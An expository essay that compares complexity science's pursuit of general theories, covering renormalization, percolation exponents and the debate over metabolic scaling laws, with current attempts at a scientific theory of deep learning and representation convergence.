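# What complexity science's search for general theories suggests about a science of deep learning

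## Complexity science and the idea of a general theory

Complexity science is the study of systems made of many interacting parts, such as economies, immune systems, cities and brains, whose joint behaviour is hard to infer from the parts. Since 1984 the field has been centred at the Santa Fe Institute, a private research institute in New Mexico. The field's best-known ambition was a general theory, one set of principles that would explain and predict behaviour across all these kinds of system. Some researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind present-day AI, now have a similar ambition for their own subject.

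### The Santa Fe Institute and complex adaptive systems

The institute grew out of weekly discussions that the chemist George Cowan began in 1982 with senior colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory. John German recounts in *Conception to birth* that the group came to want a research centre without departments. At the time, a physicist and a biologist who wanted to work together had to ask one of their two departments for money. The founders incorporated the institute in May 1984, at first under the name Rio Grande Institute. That autumn, they held two workshops where they presented some 60 invited scientists with their plan to study social questions using methods from physics, biology and computing.

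The institute took longer to settle on what it would study. Early meetings covered superstring theory, evolution and games, and adaptive neural networks (the last at Los Alamos in 1986). The most consequential early topic was economics. Citicorp had lost heavily on Latin American investments, and its future chief executive wanted to know why the bank's economists had not seen the downturn coming. The bank eventually paid $1 million over four years for a research programme on the economy as an evolving system.

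The computer scientist John Holland explained most clearly what might unite such topics. In an April 1993 paper, he called economies, ecologies, immune systems, embryos, nervous systems and computer networks "complex adaptive systems". The name reflected an "intuition that there are general principles that govern all 'cas' behavior", and Holland expected those principles to help with problems as different as trade balances and AIDS. He wrote that much of the institute's work aimed to turn the intuition into fact.

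In *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems*, Holland (2006) described four features that he thought these systems share. Many agents send and receive signals at the same time, as proteins do in a cell. Each agent follows if-then rules, performing a certain act if a certain signal is present. Groups of these rules work as reusable modules, like the cycle of eight proteins found in organisms from bacteria to elephants. The agents also change over time, mostly in ways that improve their performance. This last feature raises what Holland called the credit assignment problem. For example, after winning or losing a game, a chess player has to work out which of the early moves made the difference.

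Holland also thought existing mathematics was inadequate, because the standard tools of calculus work best on systems that settle into a steady state, and systems whose agents keep revising their rules rarely settle. He therefore relied on computer models, which he compared to thought experiments because they show what a set of mechanisms could produce but not what actually happens in nature. Thirteen years after his first statement, important parts of the theory were still missing. Every carefully studied complex adaptive system had "lever points", where a small intervention has a large and lasting effect, as a vaccine does on an immune system, but researchers had no theory of where to look for them.

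The hope for a general theory was older than the institute. In the 1940s Norbert Wiener developed cybernetics to find common laws of feedback and control in animals and machines, and Ludwig von Bertalanffy developed general systems theory to find principles that would hold for any kind of system. René Thom's catastrophe theory later classified the ways smoothly changing causes can produce sudden jumps, and Hermann Haken's synergetics described how many parts fall into a common pattern, as the atoms in a laser do.

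### The trouble over definition

Complexity scientists have never agreed on what complexity is. In *From Complexity to Perplexity*, a magazine article that described doubts within the institute itself about a unified theory, Horgan (1995) reported at least 31 proposed definitions, based on a list by the physicist Seth Lloyd. In the Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 249*, Lloyd says the number came from the title of a talk, which borrowed it from an ice-cream chain with 31 flavours, and he thinks the true count was considerably higher. He had spent a month in a library basement at MIT looking up measures of complexity and found that nearly every field had its own, which worked well enough within that field. Computer scientists, for example, count the operations that a program needs, but it is far from obvious how to apply that measure to the metabolism of a bacterium.

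Lloyd sorted the measures by which of three questions they answer: how hard the thing is to describe, how hard it is to create, and how organized it is. Holovatch, Kenna and Thurner (2016) adopt this scheme in *Complex systems*. The answers to these questions can conflict. Algorithmic complexity, a measure of description, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of symbols. A string of a billion ones scores very low, since "print a billion ones" is a complete program, while a record of a billion coin flips scores extremely high, because the shortest program has to contain the whole list. By this measure, as Horgan pointed out, the output of typing monkeys is more complex than *Finnegans Wake*.

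Charles Bennett's logical depth instead measures how much computation it takes to create an object, by counting the steps that its shortest program has to run. The ones and the coin flips both score low, while the first billion digits of pi score high because the short program that produces them has to run for a long time. Effective complexity measures organization. Gell-Mann and Lloyd define it as the length of a compressed description of a thing's regularities, with everything random left out. For the air in a room, that description gives the temperature, pressure and chemical make-up, but not the paths of single molecules. Somebody must first decide which features count as regularities, though, and the result depends a good deal on that decision.

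Later writers mostly gave up on measuring complexity with a single number. The textbook *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) no longer treats a universal measure as a valid scientific target. *Measuring complexity* (2019) explains that there could not be one because complexity is a collection of features, not all of them present in every complex system. Any measure therefore captures a feature rather than complexity itself. Holland was untroubled by this, observing that biology advances rapidly without a sharp definition of "life" or "species". His reply is a fair defense of research in general, but it helps less with a claim about *all* complex systems, which nobody can test without knowing which systems are complex.

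David Krakauer, the institute's president since 2015, has proposed a stricter rule. In a 2023 interview on the podcast Mindscape, he said that what complex systems have in common is that "they internally encode the world in which they live". A microbe does this in its genome, an animal in its neurons. A hurricane organizes itself but stores no record of its surroundings that it could use, so Krakauer excludes it, along with the Milky Way. In *The Complex World*, he grants that a virus involves no new physics that a crystallizing mineral lacks. The difference between them still calls for new theory, since good theories of brains look nothing like fundamental physics.

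Other definitions of complexity cover different systems. *Big Data Needs a Big Theory to Go with It*, a Scientific American article that calls for "universal laws of complexity" modeled on thermodynamics, includes galaxies among its examples. Holovatch and colleagues define a system as complex when the states of its parts and the interactions between them keep changing each other. For example, a person's friends influence how they vote, which in turn influences who their friends are. Even general relativity fits this definition, because matter reshapes space as it moves through it.

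### Four meanings of "general theory"

People have used the word "theory" almost as loosely as "complexity". Those who spoke of a general theory meant at least four different claims: that unlike systems share a statistical pattern, that they share large-scale behaviour, that they share a mechanism, or that they share an organizing principle. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the others.

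The statistical pattern that complexity scientists looked for most was the power law, a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another:

y = c·x^a

The fixed power a is the exponent. For cities, Holovatch and colleagues list an exponent of 1.27 for the number of new patents as a function of population, and 0.83 for road surface. When a city's population doubles, the number of new patents rises by a factor of 2^1.27, or about 2.4, and the road surface by 2^0.83, or about 1.8. The larger city therefore has about 20 per cent more new patents per head and 11 per cent less road. These factors are the same whether a city grows from 100,000 people to 200,000 or from five million to ten million. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. The constant c depends on the units, such as whether roads are measured in square feet or square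 metres. The exponent does not, which is one reason theorists care about it so much. A theory should predict the exponent, since it is easy to fit one to data.

Power laws appear in many fields. In 1896 Vilfredo Pareto described one in the distribution of wealth, and in 1913 Felix Auerbach described one in the sizes of towns. Word frequencies in a long text follow a power law with an exponent near −1, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. Holovatch and colleagues write that linguists no longer think, as they did for a long time, that this exponent is the same for every language, author and genre. They also warn that two phenomena can follow the same power law for quite different reasons.

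Shared large-scale behaviour is a stronger claim. A magnet loses its magnetism above a certain temperature, and the difference between liquid and vapour disappears at a certain temperature and pressure. Near these critical points, the magnet's response to an outside field and the fluid's compressibility both grow as power laws. For a large class of magnets, the exponents match those of fluids, even though magnets and fluids have very little in common at the atomic level. This is more than a resemblance between two graphs, because physicists can calculate the exponents and show why the atomic details don't affect them.

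Different systems share a mechanism when the same process operates in each. The standard example is "the rich get richer", which Udny Yule and later Herbert Simon worked out mathematically. If something grows in proportion to its current size, a power law follows. This process may explain the number of species in a genus, the citations that scientific papers receive and the links between the nodes of a network. Researchers can test such a claim directly, for example by checking whether papers gain new citations in proportion to those they already have.

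An organizing principle, the most ambitious of the four and the hardest to pin down, describes a condition that a whole class of systems tends towards or needs. The best-known candidate is the "edge of chaos". Christopher Langton and Norman Packard experimented with cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change state according to their neighbours, and concluded that the ability to store and process information peaks in a narrow zone between rigid order and chaos. Enthusiasts then extended the claim to amoebae and bond traders. Holland also sought principles of this kind for all complex adaptive systems, but had not yet found them.

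A general theory of complexity need not predict every detail. According to the Scientific American article, a theory can't be expected to give the date of the next financial crash, but it should give the probability of a crash within a few years. In *The Theory of Everything*, the physicist Geoffrey West (2014) called for a "Grand Unified Theory of Complexity" but doubted that even an infinite number of equations could fully capture most complex adaptive systems. He wanted a quantitative framework for their coarse features, and he expected it to remain incomplete.

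### Neural networks and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each of the previous layer's outputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the sum. A common rule replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a nonlinear rule, a hundred layers could compute nothing that a single layer could not. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and large language models have many billions of them. Engineers choose the network's layout, called its architecture, and training sets the parameters.

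Training starts from random parameters and a set of examples. The loss is a number that measures the network's error on those examples. In a language model, it is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. For every parameter one can calculate how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly, and the list of all these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step against its slope:

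θ_new = θ_old − η·∇L(θ_old)

Here θ denotes the parameters, L the loss, ∇L its gradient, and η the learning rate, which sets the step size.

A network with one parameter shows how this works. The network multiplies its input by w, and its only training example is an input of 2 with a correct answer of 6, so w should be 3. The loss is the squared error. With w = 1, the output is 2, the loss is 16 and the slope of the loss is −16. At a learning rate of 0.05, the first step moves w to 1.8 and reduces the loss to 5.76, and the second moves w to 2.28 and reduces the loss to about 2.07. At a learning rate of 0.3, the first step moves w past 3 to 5.8, and the loss rises to 31.36. Large networks train by the same rule, usually on a small batch of examples at each step. In Holland's terms, the gradient is an answer to the credit assignment problem, because it gives each parameter its share of the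 error.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that deep learning is a favourable subject for a theorist. The architecture, data, loss and update rule are all known exactly, and researchers can record every weight at every step of training, whereas an ecologist has to infer the rules of an ecosystem from observation. It is still hard to work out what billions of parameters do together, because the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter depends on the current values of the others, and because nobody has found a simple way to characterize the structure of the data. Complexity science started from the same difficulty of deriving the behaviour of a whole from parts that can be plainly seen.

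Simon and colleagues believe that a general theory of this process is emerging, and they propose calling it "learning mechanics." They are partly motivated by safety, since a technology that nobody can clearly describe is hard to regulate. Researchers in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, are also looking for general principles that would still hold for systems more capable than today's. Complexity scientists began a similarly ambitious search four decades ago. They proposed several candidates for a general theory, which other scientists have had time to test. One can therefore ask under which conditions a candidate succeeded and whether neural networks and alignment meet those conditions.

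## Universality and renormalization

Physicists had good reason to look for general laws in new places because they had already found one. Around 1970 they worked out why magnets and fluids share exponents near their critical points. Their method, renormalization, repeatedly averages over small-scale detail and tracks how a system's parameters change.

### Critical points and universality classes

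In the comparison between a magnet and a fluid, magnetization corresponds to the fluid's density, and the external magnetic field to its pressure. *Scaling Properties, Fractals, and the Renormalisation Group Approach to Percolation* (Stauffer, 2007) extends the comparison to percolation, a purely geometrical model with no temperature or forces.

In site percolation, each site of a large lattice is either occupied, with probability p, or empty, regardless of its neighbours. Neighbouring occupied sites form clusters. At low p the clusters are small, and at high p one of them stretches across the whole lattice. The change comes at a sharp threshold, p_c. The chemist Paul Flory published the first theory of this kind in 1941, to describe how rubber vulcanizes. Close to the threshold, the typical width of the clusters, known as the correlation length ξ, grows as a power law:

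ξ ∝ |p − p_c|^(−ν)

In two dimensions the exponent ν is 4/3, so the clusters become about 2.5 times as wide each time the distance to the threshold halves. Stauffer's values for several lattices show which features depend on the details:

| Lattice | Threshold p_c | Exponent ν |
|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb (two dimensions) | 0.697 | 4/3 |
| Square (two dimensions) | 0.593 | 4/3 |
| Triangular (two dimensions) | 0.5 | 4/3 |
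| Simple cubic (three dimensions) | 0.312 | 0.88 |
| Face-centred cubic (three dimensions) | 0.199 | 0.88 |

The threshold differs from lattice to lattice, while the exponent depends only on the number of dimensions. Systems with the same exponents form a universality class. Ordinary fluids, for example, are in the same class as magnets whose atoms can point only up or down.

Universality has exceptions even within physics. Some thermal phase transitions do not follow it, and the exponent for a percolating material's electrical conductivity differs between overlapping spheres and a lattice. Flory had started from the problem of how real polymers link, and Stauffer adds that more than sixty years later researchers still did not fully agree on whether percolation exponents apply to it.

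### Renormalizing a triangular lattice

Leo Kadanoff proposed grouping neighbouring sites into blocks, and Kenneth Wilson turned this idea into a general method, for which he won the 1982 Nobel Prize in Physics. Stauffer compares a block to an electoral district, which sends a single representative to parliament regardless of how its residents voted.

Site percolation on a triangular lattice is a particularly simple case. Divide the lattice into triangles of three neighbouring sites, and replace each triangle with one new site. The new site is occupied if at least two of the three old ones were. Any two sites in a triangle touch, so this majority rule picks out exactly the triangles that a path of occupied sites can cross. All three sites are occupied with probability p³. Exactly two are occupied with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any of the three could be the empty one. The probability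 that a new site is occupied is therefore:

p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The new sites form another triangular lattice, so we can repeat the step indefinitely. If p starts at 0.4, it falls to 0.352, 0.284, 0.197, 0.101 and then 0.028. If it starts at 0.6, it rises to 0.648, 0.716, 0.803, 0.899 and then 0.972. From far enough away, then, the first lattice looks empty and the second looks full. The step leaves p unchanged only at the fixed points, which are 0, 1/2 and 1. The fixed point at 1/2 is the percolation threshold, where the lattice looks statistically the same at every magnification.

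The exponent depends on how quickly nearby values move away from 1/2. The slope of p′ is 6p − 6p², which equals 1.5 at the fixed point, so each step multiplies a small distance from the threshold by 1.5. For example, 0.51 becomes 0.515. Each step also changes the unit of length. A triangle takes up three times the area of a single site, so the new sites are √3 times as far apart as the old ones. The actual correlation length must come out the same on both lattices, a condition that *Quantum site percolation on triangular lattice and the integer quantum Hall effect* (2008) writes as:

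√3 · |p′ − 1/2|^(−ν) = |p − 1/2|^(−ν)

Since p′ is 1.5 times as far from 1/2 as p is, 1.5^ν must equal √3, and so:

ν = ln(√3) / ln(1.5) ≈ 1.35

This is within 2 per cent of the exact value of 4/3.

Each step discards information, because it reduces a triangle's eight possible arrangements to whether a majority of its sites were occupied. The rule can also add or remove connections. Two neighbouring triangles can both count as occupied although their occupied sites do not touch, and a path through the only occupied site in a triangle disappears. A full calculation would need further parameters to track these connections.

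The good result therefore depends partly on the choice of lattice. Stauffer points out that for other lattices or blocks, the fixed point does not generally match the true threshold, though it approaches it as the blocks get larger. A similar small-block calculation for a square lattice, with random links instead of random sites, gives an exponent of 1.43. In *A real-space renormalization group for site and bond percolation*, an early paper on renormalizing these probabilities directly, Reynolds, Stanley and Klein (1977) reported excellent agreement with other calculations for thresholds but only good agreement for the exponent. According to the review *Recent advances in percolation theory and its applications* (2015), however, averaging over blocks gives the critical exponents only for the Bethe lattice, an endlessly branching tree without loops.

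The calculation does show why details stop mattering. Near the critical point, the correlation length is far larger than the spacing between sites, so large-scale behaviour depends on many sites together and hardly at all on any one. Repeated averaging also shrinks most differences between systems. A realistic model of a magnet or fluid has many parameters besides temperature, including the strength and range of the forces between atoms. Physicists call a parameter relevant if its distance from the fixed point grows at each step, and irrelevant if that distance shrinks. Suppose an irrelevant detail halves at each step while the distance from the threshold grows by a factor of 1.5. After ten steps, the detail has shrunk to about a thousandth of its original size and the distance from the threshold has grown about 58-fold. Two systems that differ only in irrelevant details therefore end up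 near the same fixed point and have the same exponents, which depend only on the slopes there.

### Which other systems qualify

This explanation works for systems that are close to a critical point and have very many similar parts, which interact in a known way. Away from a critical point, the averaging soon gives a trivial result, like the empty and full lattices above. The coarse-graining must also be repeatable, which means that a block of parts has to behave much like a single part.

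Organisms fail most of these conditions. A human body has trillions of cells, but a neuron is very different from a liver cell, the two communicate through many specific molecules, and a liver does not behave like a big cell. Markets come somewhat closer. They can have many thousands of traders, and one can average prices over days, then weeks, then months. But traders revise their rules as they learn, which is why Holland thought the standard mathematics was inadequate. Economists also have no agreed measure of how far a market is from a critical point.

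Networks are a mixed case. An Erdős–Rényi random graph, which links every pair of nodes with the same small probability, has a universality class. Stauffer places it with percolation in six or more dimensions, where the exponent ν is 1/2. Real networks are often less uniform. In an airline network, some airports have hundreds of connections and others have one or two, and there is no obvious way to divide the network into equal blocks.

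Many physicists took the lesson of renormalization into these fields anyway. Shalizi (2021) describes how this happened in *The Genealogy of Complexity*, using a book outline he wrote in 2003 after several years at the Santa Fe Institute. He recalls that the physicist Per Bak summed up the lesson as "details don't matter". Physicists of that generation had seen toy models make accurate quantitative predictions, but few had studied statistics, and they tended to ignore existing theories in the fields they entered. Some also took power laws as signs of a critical point, though power laws have other causes. Shalizi judged that the successes were mostly methods of analysing data and models of things that are themselves toy models, such as artificial neural networks.

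### Infinitely wide networks

Neural networks meet some of the conditions. Before training, the neurons within a layer are interchangeable, and the rules by which they interact are known exactly. Real networks are finite, but the mathematics is much simpler for infinite ones, so theorists often study what happens as the width, the number of neurons per layer, grows without bound. Simon and colleagues liken this infinite-width limit to the thermodynamic limit in physics, where the number of particles and the volume of a system both go to infinity. Near the thermodynamic limit, a gas has a steady pressure even though each molecule moves unpredictably.

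Before training, when the weights are still random, each neuron sums many small, independent contributions. The sum follows a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, almost regardless of how the individual contributions are distributed. An average over a layer of N neurons fluctuates by an amount proportional to 1/√N, so a layer of 10,000 neurons fluctuates a tenth as much as a layer of 100. As N goes to infinity, the network's outputs form a Gaussian process. If their average is zero, a single function, the kernel K(x, x′), describes their statistics completely. The kernel gives the covariance between the outputs for two inputs x and x′, or how strongly they vary together from one random set of weights to another. This is a drastic coarse-graining, since one function replaces all the individual weights.

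In some forms of training the outputs remain Gaussian throughout, but wide networks can also train in ways that change the kernel. Details average out here simply because there are so many neurons, as they do in a gas far from a critical point. Untrained deep networks have a critical point in how signals pass from layer to layer, but width alone does not bring a network near it.

### Renormalization applied to a neural network

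Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, start from the infinite-width limit and study what happens when a network departs from it slightly. They first had to decide what counts as small-scale detail. In a magnet, the distances between atoms make this obvious, but neural networks have no agreed notion of scale.

Their solution relies on the kernel. One can write a function of the network's inputs as a sum of standard patterns, or modes, much as one can write a sound as a sum of pure tones. Each mode k has a variance λ_k, which measures how much of it tends to appear in the outputs of an untrained network. For many real datasets, the variances fall as a power law, λ_k ∝ k^(−1−α). After training on P examples, the network reproduces this fraction of each mode in the correct answer:

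λ_k / (λ_k + κ/P)

Here κ sets the strength of regularization, which keeps the network from fitting its examples too closely. When κ/P is 0.01, the network recovers 99 per cent of a mode with variance 1 but only 1 per cent of a mode with variance 0.0001. When α is 0.2, ten times as many examples let the network learn about seven times as many modes.

The modes with the smallest variance take the place of atomic detail. Each step averages over them, renumbers the remaining modes to fill the original range, and calculates how the theory's parameters change. One parameter, U, measures the departure from the Gaussian case, which can come from either finite width or a fourth-power term added to the loss.

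The theory's main prediction is that U matters less as the dataset grows. U increases with each step of averaging, but the averaging stops once it reaches modes that the network can learn. With more data, it stops sooner, so U grows less. Two networks that differ in U should therefore behave increasingly alike, and their error should eventually fall with P as it does for a Gaussian process. In the main example, the systematic part of the Gaussian error falls as P^(−0.25) and the part due to random variation as P^(−0.17). The corrections from U fall faster, with exponents between −0.33 and −0.5, but Peraza Coppola and colleagues expect them to remain significant for any realistic dataset.

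The predictions agreed well with simulations. One simulation compared a system trained on 500 examples with a reference system trained on 1,000. With the same settings, the 500-example system made larger errors, after adjusting for the number of examples. When the researchers instead used the values of κ and U from the renormalization calculation, its errors matched the reference system's on the modes the two shared.

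These conditions were favourable, though, because U was small, regularization was strong, and the researchers had chosen the function the network was to learn. Strong regularization let them ignore differences between random datasets. The theory therefore predicts the same error on new examples as on training examples, but the gap between the two is one of the main things people want a theory of learning to explain. Peraza Coppola and colleagues leave the comparison with real networks for later work.

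The universality they find is also weaker than in percolation, where the number of dimensions determines the exponent. Here the exponents depend on α and on a similar number for the function being learned, so networks trained on different data can have different exponents. The equations also change as the averaging proceeds, so they have no fixed point of the usual kind except the Gaussian one.

### Do networks learn the same representations?

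Researchers can also look for universality without a theory, by training different networks and comparing their representations. A representation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for an input. These numbers place the input in a high-dimensional space, where inputs that the network treats alike lie close together. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the reality behind the data. Work on "natural abstractions" in AI alignment rests on a similar idea.

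Their measure of similarity uses nearest neighbours. For each input, they find the ten or so closest other inputs in each network's representation and count how many appear on both lists. A score of 1 means the lists always match. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks resembled each other more closely, while weak models varied. The researchers then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, even though most of the vision models had not been trained on text.

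The agreement score was only 0.16, meaning that the two representations shared, on average, fewer than two of each input's ten neighbours. That is still well above chance, since two unrelated representations would score only about 0.01 on about a thousand picture-caption pairs. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and full agreement is noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests several reasons why different networks' representations converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for just one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. The paper also proves that, in an idealized world, certain networks trained to recognize which observations occur together will arrive at the same table of similarities, whether they learn from images or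 text. The proof assumes that each kind of observation captures everything about the underlying events, but real pictures and sentences don't. For example, no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Consistent with this, language and vision models agreed more when the captions were more detailed.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that compares the overall arrangement of the points instead of each point's neighbours, gives unrelated representations a positive score that rises with the number of dimensions, so wider networks look more alike. Deeper networks also look more alike, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Increasing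 the depth of both networks from 12 layers to 48 raises the number of pairs to choose from from 144 to 2,304.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. They then counted only the similarity above a threshold τ that the shuffled data rarely exceeded:

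corrected score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

Anything below the threshold counts as zero. An observed score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4, for example, becomes about 0.17.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the CKA score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of points can be fitted to another, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student.

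*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while measures such as CKA are global and depend on them. To get a global measure that ignores distances, the researchers linked all the inputs in each network into a single tree of the shortest possible total length, then counted how many links two networks shared, whatever the links' lengths. All 204 pairs shared significantly more links than chance would give, and larger models generally shared more. When the researchers also required the lengths of the shared links to match, so that a link counted for little unless its two lengths were within roughly 1 per cent of each other, only 5.5 per cent of the agreement remained. For the local measure, 5.8 per cent remained.

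A drop was inevitable under such a strict requirement, as You and colleagues recognize. More tellingly, stricter requirements also weakened the tendency for agreement to increase with model size. Their evidence for global agreement is less clear because a tree of this kind always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree measure overlaps with the local one. This overlap helps explain the rank correlation of 0.968 between the two measures.

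Shared neighbours are much weaker evidence of universality than shared exponents, because renormalization predicts the exponent for percolation, while no theory predicts a neighbour score of 0.16. Huh and colleagues also note that networks may resemble each other partly because the people who build them have similar goals and hardware. *Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026) applies renormalization to attention, the operation that lets a language model relate the words of a text to one another, and sets out what universality in the physicist's sense would require. Networks with different weights, training data or settings would need to have the same fixed point, and small deviations from it would need to grow or shrink at the same rates. The paper does not test this, because its analysis keeps the network fixed.

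## Scaling laws in organisms and cities

A scaling law relates a system's size to some other property of it, usually as a power law. The best-known one in biology concerns basal metabolic rate, which is the power an animal uses while it rests, fasts and is neither hot nor cold. In 1932 Max Kleiber compared 13 species of mammals and concluded that metabolic rate B varies with body mass M as:

B ∝ M^(3/4)

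Biologists had expected an exponent of 2/3 because a resting animal loses heat mainly through its surface. If large and small animals have the same shape, surface area grows as the square of length and mass as the cube, so heat loss grows as M^(2/3). According to *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling*, Max Rubner checked this on dogs in 1883. Kleiber's value of 3/4 was at first only a rounded fit, and *Coevolution of body size and metabolic rate in vertebrates* suggests that it appealed partly because it made slide-rule calculations easier. Biologists later found other exponents near multiples of 1/4, such as 1/4 for lifespan and −1/4 for heart rate, and Kleiber's fit became known as Kleiber's law.

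In 1997 Geoffrey West and the biologists James Brown and Brian Enquist derived the 3/4 exponent from the geometry of blood vessels. Their model, usually called WBE, became complexity science's best-known quantitative theory. *Red Herrings and Rotten Fish*, a reply to critics by West, Savage and colleagues, described quarter-power laws as holding across all of life, from molecules and microbes to ecosystems.

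### Deriving the exponent from blood vessels

*Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory* (Savage, Deeds and Fontana, 2008) lists eight assumptions in the WBE model. The central one is that the network supplying the body, not heat loss or anything else, determines how metabolic rate depends on mass. In mammals this network is the blood vessels. The aorta splits into n branches, each branch splits into n more, and so on for N levels down to the capillaries. The model treats all vessels at one level as identical and keeps n the same at every fork, so level k has n^k vessels.

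Two more assumptions concern the capillaries. They are the same size in every species, and all the oxygen reaches the tissues through them. Each capillary therefore supports the same amount of metabolism in a mouse as in a whale, and metabolic rate is proportional to the number of capillaries:

B ∝ N_cap = n^N

The volume of blood in the network depends on the length and radius of the vessels. The lengths follow from the assumption that the network reaches every part of the body. A vessel of length l supplies a region with a volume of about l³. The regions at each level must together fill the same body, so a region at one level has 1/n the volume of a region at the level above. Vessel length is therefore multiplied by n^(−1/3) from one level to the next.

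The radii follow from the assumption that evolution has minimized the energy lost in pumping blood. In large vessels the blood moves in pulses, and part of each pulse bounces back at a fork unless the branches together have the same cross-section as their parent. Cross-section is proportional to r², so each of the n branches must have 1/n of the parent's r², and the radius is multiplied by n^(−1/2) at each level. The same assumption implies that blood volume is proportional to body mass.

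A vessel's volume is πr²l. From one level to the next, the number of vessels grows by a factor of n, r² shrinks by n^(−1) and length shrinks by n^(−1/3). The blood in a whole level therefore changes by this factor:

n × n^(−1) × n^(−1/3) = n^(−1/3)

If vessels split in two, each level holds about 26 per cent more blood than the level below it. The capillaries together hold N_cap times the volume of one capillary. N levels further up, the aorta holds n^(N/3) times as much as all the capillaries, and n^(N/3) is the same as N_cap^(1/3). In a very large network the levels near the heart contain nearly all the blood, so:

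M ∝ V_blood ∝ N_cap^(4/3)

Since B is proportional to N_cap, it is proportional to M^(3/4).

The exponent does not depend on the branching ratio n, so it is the same whether vessels split in two or in three. Percolation exponents are similarly independent of the type of lattice. Both kinds of exponent do depend on the number of dimensions. In a body with d dimensions, the WBE exponent would be d/(d + 1).

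A 400-kilogram horse weighs 10,000 times as much as a 40-gram mouse. With an exponent of 3/4, the horse would use 1,000 times as much power as the mouse, or 1/10 as much per gram. With an exponent of 2/3, it would use about 460 times as much, or about 1/22 as much per gram. Over this range of sizes, the small difference between the exponents changes the prediction by more than a factor of two.

### Two-thirds or three-quarters

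*Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism*, by Dodds, Rothman and Weitz, found less support in the data for Kleiber's law than its reputation suggested. The five species under 10 kilograms in Kleiber's own data give an exponent of 0.667, and the eight heavier ones give 0.754. Some of the later confirmations were not independent. Samuel Brody's influential list of 67 mammals contained 32 artificial entries, most of which Brody had calculated from earlier formulas. Axel Hemmingsen drew a line with a slope of 0.73 through his data instead of fitting one, because Kleiber and Brody had already established that value.

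In a larger collection of 391 mammals, Dodds and colleagues found an exponent of 0.668 for the 357 species up to 10 kilograms and 0.710 for the whole set. For 398 bird species they found 0.666. They argued that 2/3 should be the default, rather than a new law replacing the old one, because simple geometry predicts it, and that anyone claiming another value should have to show that the data rule out 2/3.

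*Mammalian basal metabolic rate is proportional to body mass(2/3)* (White and Seymour, 2003) accounted for body temperature, digestion and shared ancestry in 619 species, and found no support for an exponent of 3/4. Savage (2004) and several co-authors, defending the WBE model, responded with their own compilation of 626 mammals. They argued for 3/4, fitting lines both to single species and to averages over groups of species. *Allometric scaling of mammalian metabolism*, a later review by White and Seymour, shows how much the exponent depends on such choices. It was 0.686 for strictly basal measurements, 0.675 after adjustment to a common body temperature, and 0.712 for resting rates measured under other conditions.

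Much of this disagreement came from fitting straight lines to a curve. *Curvature in metabolic scaling* (Kolokotrones, Savage and colleagues, 2010) used measurements of 637 mammal species and found that the relation bends upwards on logarithmic axes. After correction for body temperature, the slope rises from 0.57 for the smallest mammals to 0.87 for the largest. Doubling an animal's mass thus adds about 48 per cent to its metabolic rate among the smallest mammals and 83 per cent among the largest, while Kleiber's law gives 68 per cent at every size. The fitted exponent will therefore be near 2/3 for a collection with many small mammals and near 3/4 for one with more large mammals. *Data from necropsy studies and in vitro tissue studies* (Painter, 2005) had already reported a rising slope in two of the earlier collections.

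The curve explains only slightly more of the variation in the logarithm of metabolic rate than a straight line does, 96.1 per cent compared with 95.8 per cent. But the straight line's errors are systematic and largest at the extremes. The curve, unlike the line, correctly predicted the metabolic rates of an orca and an elephant that the researchers had left out of the fit. Extrapolating from a fitted exponent is therefore risky even when the fit looks excellent, and this applies equally to the scaling laws of neural networks.

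### The model at realistic sizes

The WBE model predicts a curve too, because its derivation of 3/4 is exact only for an infinitely large animal. In small vessels blood flows smoothly, and most of the energy loss comes from friction with the vessel walls. To keep friction low, the radius has to shrink by a factor of only n^(−1/3) per level, so the total cross-section grows at each fork and the blood slows down. The volume of blood then changes by a factor of n × n^(−2/3) × n^(−1/3) = 1 from one level to the next, so every level of small vessels holds the same amount.

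West, Brown and Enquist calculated that when vessels split in two, the friction zone takes up the last 24 levels before the capillaries. On their account a shrew has only 25 levels and a human about 34. Nearly all of a shrew's blood is therefore in the friction zone, where volume grows almost in proportion to the number of capillaries and the exponent is close to 1. In larger animals, the levels near the heart hold a larger share of the blood, and the exponent falls towards 3/4. When Savage, Deeds and Fontana fitted a straight line to model animals ranging in size from a shrew to a whale, the exponent was 0.81, which is outside the 95 per cent confidence interval of every exponent measured for mammals.

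The slope falls with body size in the model but rises in the data, which is a more serious problem than the error in the slope's value. An infinite limit approximates a gas well, but not a mammal with 24 of its 34 levels in the friction zone.

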